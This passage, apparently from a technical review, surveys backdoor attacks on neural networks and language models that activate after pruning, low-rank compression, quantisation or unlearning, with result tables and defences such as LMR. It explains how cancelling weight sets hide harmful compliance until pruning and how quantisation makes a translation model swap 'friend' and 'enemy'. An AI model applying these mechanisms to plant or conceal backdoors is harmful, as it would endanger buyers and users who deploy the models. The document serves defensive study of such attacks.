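The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair. On average, the trigger worked on 93% of source-class images in the backdoored networks and 53% in the clean ones, which means that much of its effect didn't depend on the backdoor. At one extreme, in a transformer that classified blood cells, the trigger's success rate was 0% without the backdoor and 89% with it. At the other, in a transformer that classified tissue images, the rate was 96% without it and 100% with it. The backdoor lowered the transformers' clean accuracy by at most three points, but it lowered one ResNet-18's by nine, a drop that an ordinary accuracy check might detect.

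Pruning, limiting the size of the weights and adding random noise left average ASRs of 88%, 82% and 83%. Neural Cleanse did not find the target label in any of the 16 cases. But these tests provide little evidence about exposure, because Eggen and colleagues limited the loss of clean accuracy to 5%, and exposure deliberately reduces it by much more.

Exposure would probably do poorly here even if the conjecture were false. The backdoor follows a direction that the normal task uses, so ruining the task is likely to disturb the backdoor too. The backdoor also moves images from only one source class to one target class, so there is little reason to expect clean images of every class to drift to a single label.

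These results all concern detection. A defender who retrains the model for long enough can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Eggen and colleagues accept that this works against their attack, though it takes nearly as much compute as training a new model.

### Language models that pruning makes harmful

A supplier can also deliver a model that passes every test and becomes harmful only after the buyer compresses it. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with pruning, which buyers often use to reduce the memory a language model needs. vLLM, a popular program for running these models, supports three pruning methods.

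The attack uses two sets of weights that cancel each other out. Suppose one set adds 5 to a harmful tendency and the other subtracts 5, so the model behaves normally. If pruning removes only the second set, the tendency returns at full strength, even without a trigger in the prompt.

Egashira and colleagues tested five models on three kinds of harm: complying with dangerous requests, refusing harmless ones, and inserting a brand name into answers. These results are for dangerous requests. Figures in brackets are for the unattacked model after the same pruning.

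| Model | ASR without pruning (%) | After Wanda, 50% of weights removed (%) | After SparseGPT, 2 of every 4 weights removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 (7.7) | 93.0 (22.0) | 50.7 (25.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0 (7.3) | 92.3 (16.3) | 19.3 (18.7) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 (3.0) | 80.7 (3.7) | 70.7 (17.0) |

Wanda removes weights that are small or that multiply small inputs. SparseGPT uses a similar ranking but also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate.

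Before pruning, the attacked Llama model complied with fewer dangerous requests than the original, so a buyer who compared the two might have preferred the attacked one. After pruning with Wanda, its attack success rate (ASR) was 92.3%. The figures in brackets are needed to interpret the table, because pruning also makes clean models less safe. With SparseGPT, the attacked Llama was hardly worse than the clean one. A defender who tried only that setting would have missed the attack, even with a clean model for comparison.

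Egashira and colleagues found partial remedies. Pruning methods use sample text to judge which weights matter. When the samples were dangerous requests paired with refusals, the attack success rate (ASR) after pruning fell to between 0.1% and 3.7% with SparseGPT at 50% sparsity, but barely changed with Wanda. Fine-tuning a pruned Qwen model on ordinary instructions didn't help, but adding examples of refusals brought its ASR close to zero after five training steps. This works only if the defender has guessed what kind of harm to correct.

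Exposure by pruning cuts the neurons that clean inputs activate most. This attack places its harmful behaviour in weights that ordinary pruning is likely to keep, including many with strong inputs. Exposure pruning might therefore delete the behaviour, while ordinary pruning would activate it. A defender worried about both kinds of attack should test copies pruned each way.

### Thresholds for low rank and pruning

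*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (Evans and Tanner, 2026) showed that low-rank approximation, a form of compression, can also activate a backdoor. It splits a weight matrix into a sum of simple parts and keeps only the largest. The number of parts kept is the rank.

In these attacks, the model produces the harmful output only if it has been compressed and the input contains a trigger. The image results are for models in which only the final layer was compressed.

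| Network | Task | Compression | ASR before (%) | ASR after (%) | CA before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Rank 10 to 8 | 10.1 | 96.2 | 85.9, 85.1 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | Rank 10 to 8 | 10.0 | 98.4 | 93.7, 93.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | Rank 10 to 8 | 10.3 | 98.1 | 92.4, 91.6 |
| VGG-16 | Tiny ImageNet | Rank 200 to 190 | 0.5 | 98.8 | 41.5, 41.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | Rank 200 to 190 | 0.7 | 99.4 | 58.3, 57.2 |
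| MobileNetV2 | Tiny ImageNet | Rank 200 to 190 | 0.6 | 98.6 | 42.3, 41.3 |
| Phi-2 (language model) | Answering questions | Rank 2,560 to 1,500 | 45.5 | 86.0 | 84.0, 77.5 |
| Phi-2 (language model) | Answering questions | 20% of weights pruned | 32.0 | 99.3 | 90.0, 64.5 |

The backdoors in the image classifiers were dormant before compression. Their ASR was about 10% on ten classes and 0.5% on 200, which is what a clean model scores when the test includes target-class images. The backdoors in Phi-2 already worked before compression on 45.5% of triggered questions in the low-rank test and 32% in the pruning test, and compression also noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. The attack on the language model is therefore much less stealthy than the attacks on the image classifiers.

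The arithmetic behind these results is simple for a final layer. Let m₀ be the correct class's lead over its nearest rival before compression, and let s be the part of that lead that comes from the dropped parts of the matrix. The prediction changes when

s > m₀

For example, if the small parts contribute 5 to the correct class's lead and the large parts contribute −2, the correct class leads by 3. Dropping the small parts leaves it behind by 2.

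Evans and Tanner also derive a limit below which compression cannot change a prediction. The prediction for an input can change only if

m₀ ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖

where ‖Δθ‖ is the total size of the change to the weights and L measures how strongly the outputs respond to such changes. They checked this on one image and a ResNet-18 with a pruning-activated backdoor. The lead was 2.55. Pruning 10% of the weights gave 1.61 on the right-hand side, so the prediction could not change. At 11% the right-hand side was 5.40 and a change became possible, but the prediction did not actually change until 17%. Over all triggered images, the ASR passed 70% at around 20% pruning.

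The limit is useful for someone who wants to compress a model only slightly, but it is not a full guarantee. L is an estimate at one set of weights and may be larger elsewhere. The check also covers one input at a time, and a defender without the trigger cannot run it on the triggered inputs that matter. Exposure changes the model far beyond any such limit, so it may activate a backdoor of this kind, which is helpful as long as nobody deploys the resulting model.

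### Quantisation and the version in use

Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, for example by rounding it to a multiple of some step s:

ŵ = s · round(w/s)

Quantisation with a step of 0.1 stores weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both as 0.3. Many different models therefore share one quantised version, and some of them behave well at full precision even if the quantised version does not.

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, applied this to military translation from English into Ukrainian. Their attack makes a quantised model swap words for friend and enemy. These are the shares of such words that each model swapped:

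| Translation model | Full precision (%) | 8-bit (%) | 4-bit, NF4 format (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-200-1.3B | 0 | 55.96 | 82.27 |
| M2M100-1.2B | 0 | 83.32 | 85.02 |

The messages were synthetic and repetitive, which probably made the swap easier to learn. The attack also lowered general translation quality at full precision by five or six points on BLEU, a 100-point scale of similarity to a reference translation, which a strict buyer might notice. In another test, two small language models that summarised political news shifted to the right after quantisation, by up to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1.

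The attacks often failed when the buyer used a different format from the one the attacker expected. An attack on NLLB aimed at 8-bit quantisation swapped 83.99% of the words in that format, 46.33% in NF4 and 5.12% in another 4-bit format. For M2M100, the figures were 86.44% in 8-bit and 5.46% in NF4. Switching formats could therefore be an easy but unreliable defence, and an attack that doesn't show up in one format may still work in another. Dardini and colleagues conclude that the defender has to test the exact version that will be used.

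### Inspecting the processed model or deploying it

Compressing a suspect model can activate a dormant attack. A defender who compresses a copy and examines it may detect the attack before anyone relies on the model, but a defender who deploys the compressed model without further tests risks putting an active attack into use.

Fine-tuning and unlearning carry the same risk. Egashira and colleagues cite earlier work on language models that turn malicious after the user fine-tunes them. Unlearning can have the same effect, as in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (June 2025) and *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (July 2026). This is harmless in an exposed model but dangerous when someone makes a working model forget some of its data and then returns it to service.

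The same applies to removal methods. RNP, ANP and fine-pruning all produce a pruned model that the defender intends to use. Even thorough tests of the original model don't cover the repaired one, so the defender should treat it as a new suspect model.

It is best to start with the version of the model that will run, after any pruning, quantisation or fine-tuning. The defender can compare it with the original on the same inputs, and with a clean model processed the same way. Unlike exposure, ordinary compression leaves most of the model's abilities intact, so a large change in behaviour is easier to interpret. This comparison should find attacks like those of Egashira and colleagues, which need no trigger in the input. It would probably miss those of Evans and Tanner, because their compressed models behave normally until the trigger appears. For those, the defender would have to expose a copy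 of the compressed model. Gradient ascent does not work directly on rounded weights, but the defender can usually convert them back to ordinary numbers first.

### A defence for both kinds of attack

*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, CVPR 2026) proposes LMR, a method for removing both ordinary backdoors and those that compression activates. LMR uses clean unlearning only to find the target label. The defender runs gradient ascent on a few clean images and takes the class with the highest average log-probability as the suspected target. In the paper's tests, this always found the right label.

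The defender then returns to the original model and trains it to keep clean images well away from class c. For each clean image from another class, the main penalty is

max(0, z_c − z_other + 3)

where z_c is the score for class c and z_other is the highest score among the other classes. Suppose c is "dog" and a picture of a cat scores 8 for "cat" and 6 for "dog". The penalty is 6 − 8 + 3 = 1, and it disappears once the dog score is at least 3 below the cat score. During this stage, the training ignores the labels of images that belong to class c, so as not to strengthen the backdoor by accident. Finally, the defender cuts the inputs to the last layer whose weights for class c changed most, and fine-tunes the model briefly so that it recognises real dogs again.

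A lead of 3 would not by itself stop a trigger that adds 12 to the dog score, so the method must also weaken the network's response to the trigger. An experiment on a BadNets model supports this. Ordinary fine-tuning left an ASR of 92.70%. Adding the main penalty lowered ASR to 69.57% with a required lead of 1 and to 4.84% with a required lead of 10. A further penalty that keeps the other classes apart lowered it to 0.69%.

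For the attacks that compression activates, Yang and colleagues applied each defence to the uncompressed ResNet-18 and then measured the ASR after compression:

| Defence | Quantisation attack (%) | Quantisation attack, distilled (%) | Pruning attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73 | 99.58 | 99.99 |
| Fine-pruning | 84.00 | 8.52 | 83.01 |
| RNP | 0.54 | 80.49 | 7.56 |
| Magnitude-based neuron pruning | 0.70 | 1.01 | 4.71 |
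| EFRAP (designed for quantisation attacks) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 99.38 |
| LMR | 0.47 | 0.14 | 1.54 |

LMR reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.77% to 0.72%, and the compressed models were as accurate on average as before. On nine ordinary attacks, it reduced the average ASR from 96.80% to 0.53%, and clean accuracy fell by half a percentage point.

Yang and colleagues write that no earlier defence handles both kinds of attack, but their figures do not quite support that. Magnitude-based neuron pruning left an average of 2.14% on the three compression attacks and 3.42% on the ordinary ones. LMR is better, mainly because it is more consistent and preserves more accuracy.

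In the same tests, RNP left an ASR of only 0.59% on SIG, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured 71.91%. This gap is far larger than most differences between defences, and the poisoning settings or the pruning threshold may explain it. A single failure on SIG therefore does not show that the attack breaks the assumption behind clean unlearning.

LMR inherits from clean unlearning the assumption that the backdoor has a single target label, which the unlearned model will reveal. If an attacker prevents unlearning from shifting predictions on clean images toward that label, LMR will push the model away from the wrong class. The tests did not include Narcissus, the two adaptive attacks or an all-to-all backdoor.
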